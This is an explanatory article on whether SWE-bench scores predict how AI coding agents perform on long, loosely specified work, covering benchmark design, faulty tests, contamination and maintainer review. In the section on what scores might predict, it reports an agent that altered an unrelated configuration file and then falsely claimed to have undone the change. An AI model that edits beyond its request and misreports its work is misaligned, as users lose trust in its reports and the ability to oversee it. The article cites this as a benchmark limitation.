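# Do SWE-bench scores predict how AI agents behave on long, loosely specified work?

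## What does SWE-bench test, and how does long, loosely specified work differ?

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that repair software. Each task combines the source code of a real public project with a written report of a problem in it. The AI system has to change the code to fix the problem, and a program then runs tests that the system could not see while it worked. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested the language models of the day, and the best of them solved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026 the top score on the benchmark's best-known subset had reached 80.9%. AI companies quote such coding scores when they launch a model, and their customers use them to choose tools. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, thinks many leaderboards do not deserve that trust.

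Much of the work people now give AI agents differs from the small repairs in SWE-bench. It can run for hours, the request may leave many details unspecified, later changes build on earlier ones, and several AI systems may share the job. Whether SWE-bench scores carry over to this work depends on how large these differences are and on what one wants the scores to predict.

### How a merged change becomes a task

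Most open-source projects keep their code and the discussion around it on a website called GitHub. A user who finds a fault files a written report called an issue. Someone writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, which is a set of proposed edits, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they approve it. Careful contributors also include tests, small programs that run the code and check the result, in the same pull request.

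To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests for each candidate before and after applying the fix, and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks.

According to the SWE-bench documentation, the record for each task contains the text of the issue, a pointer to the starting version of the repository (the project's code with its history), the human fix and the tests. The AI system gets the issue and the repository, but not the tests or the human fix, which is called the gold patch (a patch is a file that lists lines to add and remove). There are two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the problem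 is gone. Pass-to-pass tests passed both times, so they check that the repair has broken nothing else. An average task has about 120 tests, of which about nine are fail-to-pass, though six in ten tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. The system's repair must pass all the tests.

### One task from issue to grade

Jimenez and colleagues describe a task from Sphinx, which generates documentation from comments in Python code. A user had reported that Sphinx incorrectly formatted a section headed "Other Parameters" when the setting `napoleon_use_param` was on. The detailed report included the code that seemed to cause the error, examples that reproduced it and the relevant software versions.

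The researchers had trained the model, SWE-Llama, on similar fixes. It received the issue, some instructions and the full text of the files that the human fix had changed, 1,558 lines in all, and had to produce a patch. SWE-Llama changed the right function, but its code assumed the setting was always on, whereas the human fix checks the setting first. The patch failed a hidden test that builds the documentation with the setting off and compares the output with the correct text. SWE-bench gives no credit for a partly correct patch, so the task counted as unsolved.

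### Agents, harnesses and the pass rate

Current entries are agents, which can do more while working on a task than SWE-Llama could. An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a command line and a file editor. It can search the repository, open a file, edit it, run the code, read the error and try again. The harness (many papers write "scaffold") is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and stopping rule.

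The instructions in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) show how little a model can be given. The task comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The model first gets a few lines explaining that it is in the project's main folder, that the Python environment is ready, that it should use the tools and call `submit` at the end, and that it has 15 turns before a penalty applies. It then gets the issue, which reports that a function called `separability_matrix` gives wrong answers for more complex Astropy models and includes code that shows the problem.

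A SWE-bench score depends heavily on the harness as well as the model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites GPT-4 scores on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, that range from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one. The gap is smaller for later models, but it remains. Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness, according to Brand and Denain (2025) in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI. A team that runs the same model in a different harness for its own long jobs is therefore using a different system from the one the benchmark tested.

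The main SWE-bench score is the pass rate, the share of tasks on which every test passes. Some harnesses produce several candidate fixes and pick one, which raises the pass rate but costs more. Brand and Denain recommend the single-attempt pass rate because it is closer to what users of coding tools experience.

### SWE-bench Verified and the size of its tasks

Some of the original tasks were unfair. In one of them, the issue complained that a `copy` setting in the library scikit-learn had no effect. The hidden test demanded a warning message in exact words that the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent could not read. OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to find such cases. Three developers rated each of 1,699 tasks from 0 to 3 on two questions: does the issue say enough, and would the tests turn away a valid solution? A rating of 2 or 3 from any one of them removed the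 task, and in the end 68.3% of the tasks went. From what remained OpenAI took as many of the harder tasks as it could and drew the rest at random, to arrive at 500. It published these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and this subset is what most people have meant by a "SWE-bench score" since. (Not everyone runs all of it: Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports on the 484 tasks that work on its own machines.)

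Filtering out unclear tasks was right for an exam, but it makes Verified less informative about loosely specified work. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as underspecified, and OpenAI removed them, so Verified measures performance on clear requests. Brand and Denain point out that some of the removed tasks might have been solvable with more context.

The tasks are also small. Brand and Denain, using the developers' estimates of how long an experienced engineer would need, put 39% of the tasks under 15 minutes, 52% between 15 minutes and an hour, and only three of the 500 above four hours. The human fixes change an average of 5 lines in tasks under 15 minutes, 14 in those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 50 in those between one and four hours, or about 13 lines per task across these three groups. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the tasks need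 a change to only one or two lines. In a typical one, the username check in Django, a framework for building websites, accepted names that ended with a line break, and the fix replaced `$` with `\Z` in two places.

The time estimates are probably too low. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had engineers do four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks is a small sample, and the engineers may not have known the code. But even if every estimate were three times too low, most of the benchmark's tasks would still take no more than a morning.

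Bug fixes make up 87% of SWE-bench Verified, and nearly half of its tasks come from Django. This is partly because Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark from pull requests that resolve an issue and include a test, which tend to be small, isolated repairs. Designing a new feature over three weeks of debate rarely produces a pull request of this kind.

### What longer work can change

SWE-bench tasks fix many conditions that vary in everyday work, starting with how clearly the goal is stated. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) reuses the Astropy task but presents it through a simulated user, a program that plays the person making the request. In one run, this user opened with little more than a suggestion to look at the function. The agent added new code in a different file, then in its next turn withdrew that code and changed a single line in the right place. The repair was as small as in the original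 task, but the agent had to find out what the repair was supposed to be.

Feedback can also take longer to arrive. The issue in another Verified task, from the algebra library SymPy, is a couple of lines of code that crash. An agent can rerun those lines after each edit and know within seconds whether the crash is gone. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Benchmarking the Residual*, a position paper from Tencent, that the same restructuring of code may be easy when a failing test points to the fault and hard when nothing fails until the final integration, after the agent has made many other changes.

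SWE-bench starts every task from a repository that humans wrote, so an agent never has to build on its own earlier fixes. A clumsy fix that passes has no later consequences there, but on a longer job the agent has to build on it. Jimenez and colleagues noticed that human fixes often improved the surrounding code and headed off future problems, while the models solved only the stated problem. Those were 2023 models, and newer ones may well do better, but the scores still don't reflect this difference.

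SWE-bench also gives each task to one system, which works alone on its own copy of the code. When several agents share a codebase, one may read a file and another may change it before the first saves its edit.

Last, an automated grader checks SWE-bench results by running hidden tests, while in a real project a person with opinions about style, scope and maintenance decides whether to accept the work. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports a METR study in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automated grader. For some work, no standard exists at the start because the person who requested it will only know what they wanted when they see it.

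### Length, dependence and the time horizon

People tend to use "length" to mean both the number of stages in a job and how far those stages depend on each other. Peng and colleagues find five meanings of "long horizon" in use: the fewest actions that would do the job, the number of milestones that can be checked separately, the depth of the dependency chain, the time the agent spends, and the amount of history the model has in view.

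The paper contrasts two jobs. In the first, an agent renames a hundred things in a codebase, and no rename affects any other. The job has a hundred stages, but the chain of dependence is one stage deep, so if the agent gets the fortieth rename wrong, the other ninety-nine are still fine. In the second, the agent migrates a database. It changes the schema (the layout of the tables), then the storage code that reads and writes those tables, then the API through which other programs request the data, then the client program that people use. This job has only four stages, but each depends on the one before, so the chain is four deep. If the new schema stores dates in the wrong form, the agent may write three more layers that use the wrong form and discover the mistake only at the end.

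Counting an agent's turns does not distinguish the two jobs, since a single command can rename things in hundreds of files while finding one obscure bug can take dozens of turns. Peng and colleagues concede that their own counts depend on how the work is divided. The distinction still matters for interpreting failures, because a job with more stages gives an agent more chances to make a mistake even when no stage is hard. They therefore propose comparing success on a whole task with success on its stages when tested separately.

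In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn against confusing a task's horizon, the number of steps it requires, with the model's context window or the system's memory. The context window limits how much text the model can take in at once, while the whole system determines whether information survives from one session to the next. A harness that keeps summarising its progress can take a model with a short context window through a long task, so a bigger context window is not in itself evidence of competence at long work.

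The best-known measure of task length avoids these problems by using human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues at METR estimated a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes for a leading system in 2025, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 50 minutes. Newer models have much longer horizons. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself runs, and few employers would accept a 50% success rate. It also doesn't measure how much a task's steps depend on each other, since the renames and the migration might both take a person an afternoon.

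### Where the benchmark stands now

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the subset it had helped create, and asked other developers to stop too. It cited faulty tests and signs that models had seen the tasks during training. Progress had also slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

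Although the subset has fallen out of use, SWE-bench Pro and newer benchmarks keep its design. They give an agent a repository and a written request, then grade the result with checks that their makers fixed in advance. The required changes are now larger.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Projects | What the agent is told | Size of the reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2023) | 2,294 | 12 | Issue text, 195 words on average | 33 lines on average |
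| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | 500 | 12 | Issue text, screened for clarity | 5, 14 or 50 lines on average, by estimated time |
| SWE-bench Pro (2025) | 1,865 | 41 | Rewritten issue plus a list of requirements | 107 lines on average |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE (2026) | 100 | 87 | Change request, median 148 words | Median 471 lines |

Deng and colleagues describe SWE-bench Pro as long-horizon work that may take a professional hours or days, but its tasks are not loosely specified. To remove ambiguity, their annotators wrote out the requirements for each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions used in the tests. They acknowledge that real tasks can be vaguer and say that a version without the requirements would be interesting.

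*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) goes further in this direction, with requests that are shorter than the average SWE-bench issue but require changes many times as large. Its grader gives partial credit and includes conditions that represent what a maintainer would refuse to merge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. These scores are not pass rates and aren't comparable with the 80.9%, particularly as Pigott chose tasks that are difficult for current models. The median number of steps per run, one possible measure of length, ranged from 33 to 166 depending on the model and had little relation to the score. Each task still starts from a fixed version of human-written code.

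### Four things a score might predict

"Does SWE-bench predict performance on long work?" could mean at least four things, and the answers need not agree.

An agent that solves 80% of SWE-bench may not complete close to 80% of the tasks it is given at work. Success rates can differ widely even within one benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the tasks from public projects but 15.7% of those from startups' private code, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 42.7% to 9.1%. Using the public score to predict the private one would have given a figure nearly three times too high for GPT-5 and nearly five times too high for Claude Sonnet 4.

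A buyer might not care that success rates fall, so long as the better model on the benchmark is also the better model on the job. The order of the models can stay the same even when success rates collapse. In this example the order changed, with GPT-5 ahead on the private code, but the two models were less than a point apart on the public tasks, which is too little to rank them. The same problem affects any benchmark on which the leading models score close together.

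Forecasters want to know how fast agents are improving. They ask whether a six-point gain on SWE-bench in half a year means that agents have also improved at long work, and by how much. A benchmark with a maximum score can mislead them, because gains shrink as scores approach the maximum, even if agents are still improving at other work.

The remaining sense is about whether agents stay within the request, report honestly on what they did and coordinate with others. A pass rate is based on the final state of the code, so it gives very little information about any of this. In the SWE-DIVE run on the Astropy task, the agent also altered a configuration file, `tox.ini`, that had no bearing on the fault. It then reported that it had undone the change, but the simulated user found the file still altered and had to ask again. This is only one run, with a simulated user and a trivial file, but a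 hidden test of `separability_matrix` could pass with or without the stray edit, and whether or not the agent's report was true. The pass rate gives even less information about coordination, because SWE-bench does not require agents to share a task.

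## Does passing the tests mean the issue is solved?

When an agent passes a SWE-bench task, its code has passed the tests that came with one human fix. Usually that means the bug is gone. But contributors wrote those tests to check their own fix and didn't plan for every other solution, so the tests can fail a repair that works or pass one that doesn't. Even if the repair works, the project's maintainers may not want it. If the score doesn't reliably measure success on small repairs, it will be harder to use it to predict success on larger jobs.

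### Tests that reject good repairs

The developers who screened SWE-bench tasks in 2024 flagged 61.1% of them because the hidden tests might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% because the issue was unclear. OpenAI expected its cautious rule for removing tasks to discard some good ones too. GPT-4o, in the best open-source harness OpenAI tried, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, the screened version. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so some of the earlier failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark.

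The raters missed some faulty tasks. In June 2025 Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the five best entries on the leaderboard had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 to be faulty. If the other unsolved tasks were faulty at the same rate, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. If tasks that only one or two of the entries had solved were also faulty at that rate, the figure would be 10%. They estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

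OpenAI's audit of February 2026 covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws, a higher figure. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the issue never mentioned. One such task asks for a diagram tool in pylint, a program that checks Python code, to use type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the issue didn't ask for. For example, the human fix for one SymPy task resolved three separate issues, and the tests check all three although the agent is given only one.

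The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so the total could be higher.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used language models to review all 500 tasks in Verified. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read the issue and the tests, then judged whether every reasonable repair would pass. The researchers flagged a task as too strict if both models judged that some reasonable repairs would fail, and this was true of 23% of the tasks. On tasks whose quality was already known, the method caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, although these were mostly clear cases. One flagged task concerns a date field in Django that crashed if a user entered an enormous year. The issue as written only requires stopping the crash, but the test requires the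 exact output "0-0-0". A repair fails if it returns what the user typed, even though Django already does this with other invalid dates.

The top 30 entries solved an average of 88% of the unflagged tasks but only 31% of the flagged ones. The flagged tasks might just be harder, so this gap alone doesn't prove the tests were at fault. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude loosen the strict requirements in the flagged tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Looser tests let more patches through even when the original tests were fine. When Claude had to loosen requirements in tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

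The same model was both a reviewer and the editor of the tests, and the researchers inspected only a few of the newly passing patches. Some of those patches are probably wrong. If all of them were right, each of the 30 entries would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points, and 28 entries would change rank, some by up to ten places. Strict tests can therefore distort the models' ranking as well as their scores.

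### Tests that accept bad repairs

The tests can also accept incorrect patches, which inflates scores. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original contributor changed, not the project's full test suite. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took three tools' patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified and ran all of the developers' tests on them. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. Counting them as failures would lower the tools' scores by 4.5 points.

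Even the full suite checks only what someone thought to test. Aggarwal and Hu describe SWE-ABS, a project in which researchers generated plausible but wrong patches and then wrote tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 entries, and all 30 entries changed rank. Overly strict tests lower a pass rate and weak tests raise it, so the two effects may partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to do so equally for every model.

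### How SWE-bench Pro tried to fix the problem

Deng and colleagues tried to make the strict tests in SWE-bench Pro fair by telling the agent what the tests check. Annotators added requirements and function names to the tasks, basing them on the hidden tests.

Their example comes from Open Library, a project that aims to have a web page for every published book. The issue is a request to add Google Books as a backup source of information about books. Under the requirements, a function called `stage_from_google_books` must fetch the data, a list called `STAGED_SOURCES` must include `"google_books"`, and the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match. A developer could build a good Google Books import without choosing those names, so an agent that wasn't given these requirements could easily fail the tests.

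Deng and colleagues also tested models without the extra information. GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the rejected patches were valid, and the models may have misunderstood some of the issues. Simply deleting the requirements from a benchmark like this is a poor way to measure how well agents handle vague requests, because the hidden tests still accept only one particular answer.

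Scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). A good part of that rise may come from changes in test settings rather than new models. Deng and colleagues report 23.3% as GPT-5's score at medium reasoning effort with a cost limit of $2. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limit and 41.8% in the main results, for which they mention no cost limit.

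OpenAI also audited the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task, and they marked 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the public set. Some tests were too strict, some checked too little, and some instructions were incomplete or misleading. OpenAI put the overall share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its February recommendation of Pro.

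| Check | Tasks examined | Faults included | Estimated share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, Verified | 40 of the 85 that five top entries all failed | Unclear issues, strict tests | 5–10% |
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | Mainly strict tests and unstated requirements | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Verified | All 500 | Strict tests only | 23% |
| OpenAI, Pro | 286 suspicious tasks out of 731 | Strict or weak tests, incomplete or misleading instructions | 27–34% |
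| Aggarwal and Hu, Pro | All 731 | Strict tests only | 35% |

The estimates for Verified rise with the number of tasks examined, which suggests that the early estimates were too low. The last figure is the least certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no set of known good Pro tasks to measure false alarms on.

If a third of the tasks are broken, as the engineers found, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little explain some of these passes, because an incomplete fix can pass them, but the engineers named weak tests as the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks. To pass some of the other broken tasks, the model must have met requirements it wasn't given. It may have guessed well, followed the project's conventions, or seen the answer before.

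### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the model's training data included the tasks or their solutions. SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because its issues, fixes and tests have been on public websites for years. A model can score well by reproducing fixes from its training data without being able to solve similar problems in code outside that data, such as a company's private software.

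OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, for up to 15 turns per task, to see what they could recall. Given only the ID of the username task described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the exact fix, down to the `\Z`. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced fixes from short hints.

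The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to warn about contamination, which can inflate its rivals' scores. That's a fair concern, but OpenAI's evidence includes its own model, and readers can compare the fixes in the published transcripts with the originals.

Quizzing models on fixes doesn't measure how much memory adds to their scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the code. They reworded the issues, renamed files, classes and functions (`QuerySet` in Django might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered functions and rewrote the code around the bug, all without changing what the program does. With every disguise in place, four models' scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from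 72.8% to 66.8%.

New names caused most of the drop in performance, while rewording the issue had almost no effect. The agents also needed more steps, mostly to find their way around the code. In one Django task, an agent arrived at the same fix with and without the changes, but took 217 actions with them and 37 without.

Strange names could make any codebase harder to work with, familiar or not. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. This supports the idea that the models had been relying on familiarity, but if the model had lost the same proportion as on Verified, it would have lost only four or five tasks, and a test this small could miss that by chance. The study also relied mostly on smaller models, so it doesn't show how much memory helps the leading ones.

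Deng and colleagues designed Pro to reduce contamination. They took its public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code, because they expected AI companies to avoid training on such projects. They used the startups' private code for the same purpose. In OpenAI's tests, contamination was rarer on Pro than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The much lower scores on the startups' code may be partly due to its unfamiliarity, but those tasks could also be harder.

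### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

Even with flawless tests and no contamination, a pass would show only that the code works, and maintainers ask for more than that. The March 2026 METR study mentioned earlier compared maintainers' decisions with the automated grader's.

Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx, and one on pytest, a testing tool. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automated grader. As a check, METR also included 31 that had failed it. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told who had written each patch.

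They worked on GitHub and applied their usual standards, with two exceptions. They couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any. METR also removed leftover debugging files from the AI patches. Overlooking missing tests and removing these files both favour the agents.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. They rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, which means most of the rejected ones were close to mergeable. Reviewers who reject about a third of known good patches will also reject some good AI patches, so METR divided the AI acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would therefore score 100%.

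METR reports an average gap of 34.9 points between the grader and the maintainers before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it. These gaps imply that about 57.6% of AI attempts passed the grader and about 22.7% satisfied the maintainers. The adjustment divides the maintainers' figure by 0.68, the share of human patches they accepted, which raises it to 33.4%. The grader's figure stays at 57.6% because all of the human patches pass the grader, so the gap shrinks to 24.2 points. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have merged only a little more than half as many AI patches as the grader passed.

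The correction relies on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap would still be large across that range, from about 16 points at 55% to about 30 at 81%, and it appeared in all three projects.

METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed the grader. The 31 failed patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found that the grader had rejected a valid patch in only one of those tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's finding that 61% of failed patches pass looser tests does not necessarily contradict this, because their figure applies only to tasks with strict tests, and a maintainer may still dislike the style of a patch that passes a looser test. Twenty-seven tasks is also too few for a precise estimate, but METR's results hardly changed when it corrected for valid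 patches that the grader had rejected.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's standards, some broke other parts of the code, and some failed to fix the problem even though they had passed the tests.

The mix changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't properly solve the issue. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests fell short only on code quality, so the pass rate clearly rose while the share of patches a maintainer would merge barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was considerably weaker there than the Claude models. A model can therefore make real progress that shows up in only one of the two measures,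 the pass rate or the share of patches a maintainer would merge.

It's less clear whether the gap is growing. The grader's scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. METR calls this weak evidence. When it kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the trend was reversed.

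*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, interprets the same data more pessimistically. Its author sees a jump in acceptance rates towards the end of 2024 and no clear improvement after that. To compare a single jump with a steady slope, the author left out each data point in turn and predicted it from the others. The average squared error was 0.0117 for the jump and 0.0129 for the slope. That's a small difference for a study of five models, particularly as the author chose the jump after seeing the chart. The data are compatible with a plateau but can't establish one. They also end with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR warns that newer models might produce different results.

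METR cautions that the 24-point gap doesn't show that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. METR also used a single harness and thinks better instructions could fix many of the complaints about style. Still, the study shows that a 60% score overstates the share of a team's issues an agent can deal with when nobody reviews its work and sends it back.

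### Larger tasks

METR's earlier *Research Update* (August 2025) used 18 tasks that required bigger changes, taken from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The original maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. Their patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 for the human patches in the March 2026 study.

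Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human contributors' tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged that none could be merged without changes. Every patch had at least three of the five kinds of problem the reviewers looked for: faulty core functions, missing tests, missing documentation, formatting errors and other weaknesses in the code.

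Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, so this isn't strong evidence that the gap between tests and reviewers widens with the size of the task. If each passing patch had a 50% chance of being good enough, all four would fall short about one time in sixteen. The reviewers were also stricter than in the later study. They expected the agent to write tests, which all four passing patches lacked. Three of the four also had inadequate documentation, three had formatting errors, and one didn't fully do what the task required.

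METR also estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to finish each of the agent's 15 patches. Those that had passed the tests needed 26 minutes on average and at least 15, so a passing patch left about a third of the original work. These are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code. Both projects also have very high standards for documentation and testing, and the agent used a basic harness, so more of its patches might have been usable straight away on a less demanding project.

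## What changes when the task is vague and feedback is scarce?

In the Google Books task from SWE-bench Pro, the added requirements specify almost exactly what the agent should build. A manager who wanted the same feature might write only, "Too many of our book pages are missing details. Can we get them from Google?"

This message omits several requirements, such as what to do if Google returns several matches for a book and whether Google's information may replace what is already on a page. The agent may find some answers in the code, for instance by looking at how the existing imports handle duplicates, but it has to guess or ask about the rest.

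The goal can also change during the work. Suppose the agent builds the import as a backup, used only when the other sources have no description. The manager likes the results and now wants Google's descriptions on every page. The code has to be changed, even if both requests were clear.

Even with good instructions, some results are hard to check until late. For example, an agent can test a book import on a few books and see that it works. But if the import sometimes picks the wrong edition, nobody may notice until readers complain, and by then thousands of pages could be wrong.

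*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do office and technical work, distinguishes "openness" from "persistence". Openness is how much an agent has to discover during the work because nobody specified it beforehand, and persistence is how long the agent's responsibility lasts. An agent's responsibility for a SWE-bench task ends when it delivers the patch. In other jobs, someone still has to approve the result, or a later event may force the agent to revisit it. The survey doesn't measure how much harder a changing goal makes the work. Most of the experiments concern missing details, probably because researchers can easily delete details from an existing benchmark.

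### Removing details from the same task

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from real coding-agent sessions with the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% contained little beyond the problem or the desired feature, compared with only 7% of the benchmark issues.

The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble the real requests. GPT-5.4 sorted the contents of each issue into categories, such as the problem, the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce a fault. The researchers kept the problem, sometimes with a little extra information such as a link, and had GPT-5.4 rephrase it casually. They left the code and the reference fix unchanged.

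All seven models did worse on the rewritten tasks, by an average of 6.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9%, and MiniMax M3 from 34.1% to 30.1%. Scores dropped by an average of about nine points on bug fixes and about four on new features.

Telling the agent what the program should do instead of failing raised success on bug fixes by 8 points. Explaining why the user wanted a new feature raised success by up to 7 points. Steps to reproduce the fault and information about the user's software made no measurable difference, although both are standard parts of a bug report. Only 5% of the real requests included the desired behaviour or the reason for the feature.

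A loss of 6.4 points is fairly small, but the rewritten requests still averaged about 1,400 characters, far more than the manager's message about Google. That matched the average length of the real requests, which included code and error messages that users had pasted in. The tasks were also still benchmark tasks, with one reference fix each. Removing other details can lower scores far more: as described earlier, GPT-5 lost about two-thirds of its score when Deng and colleagues withheld the added requirements in SWE-bench Pro, partly because the hidden tests depended on them.

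### Do agents ask when something is missing?

A human developer who received the manager's message would probably ask a few questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents do the same and whether it helps. They had GPT-4o summarise all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which removed much of the detail, especially code and error messages. They then compared agents given the full issue, agents given only the summary, and agents given the summary that could also question a simulated user. GPT-4o played this user and could see the full issue.

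Asking questions helped every model, in one case raising the success rate by 74% compared with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own. But the researchers had told the agents in this comparison to ask questions, and agents almost never asked any without that instruction.

In another experiment, each agent received either a full issue or a summary and had to decide whether to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries when the instructions only allowed questions, but 18% when they said questions were critical to success. Under the stronger instructions, it asked unnecessarily about just 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any instructions. Whether an agent asks therefore depends on both the model and the instructions in its harness.

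The agents also differed in what they asked. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked about four questions per task, mostly about things it couldn't find out for itself. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, immediately asked about six questions, some of which it could have answered by reading the code. Real users might lose patience with such questions, but the simulated user always answered if it had the information. It also had the names of the files that needed changing, which a real user often wouldn't know.

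These models date from 2024 and 2025. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones and included work outside software. Some of its tasks came from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents must choose and use tools from many different services. The researchers deleted one or two important details from each task and ran it with and without a simulated user. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

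| Model | All details | One removed | One removed, questions allowed | Two removed | Two removed, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
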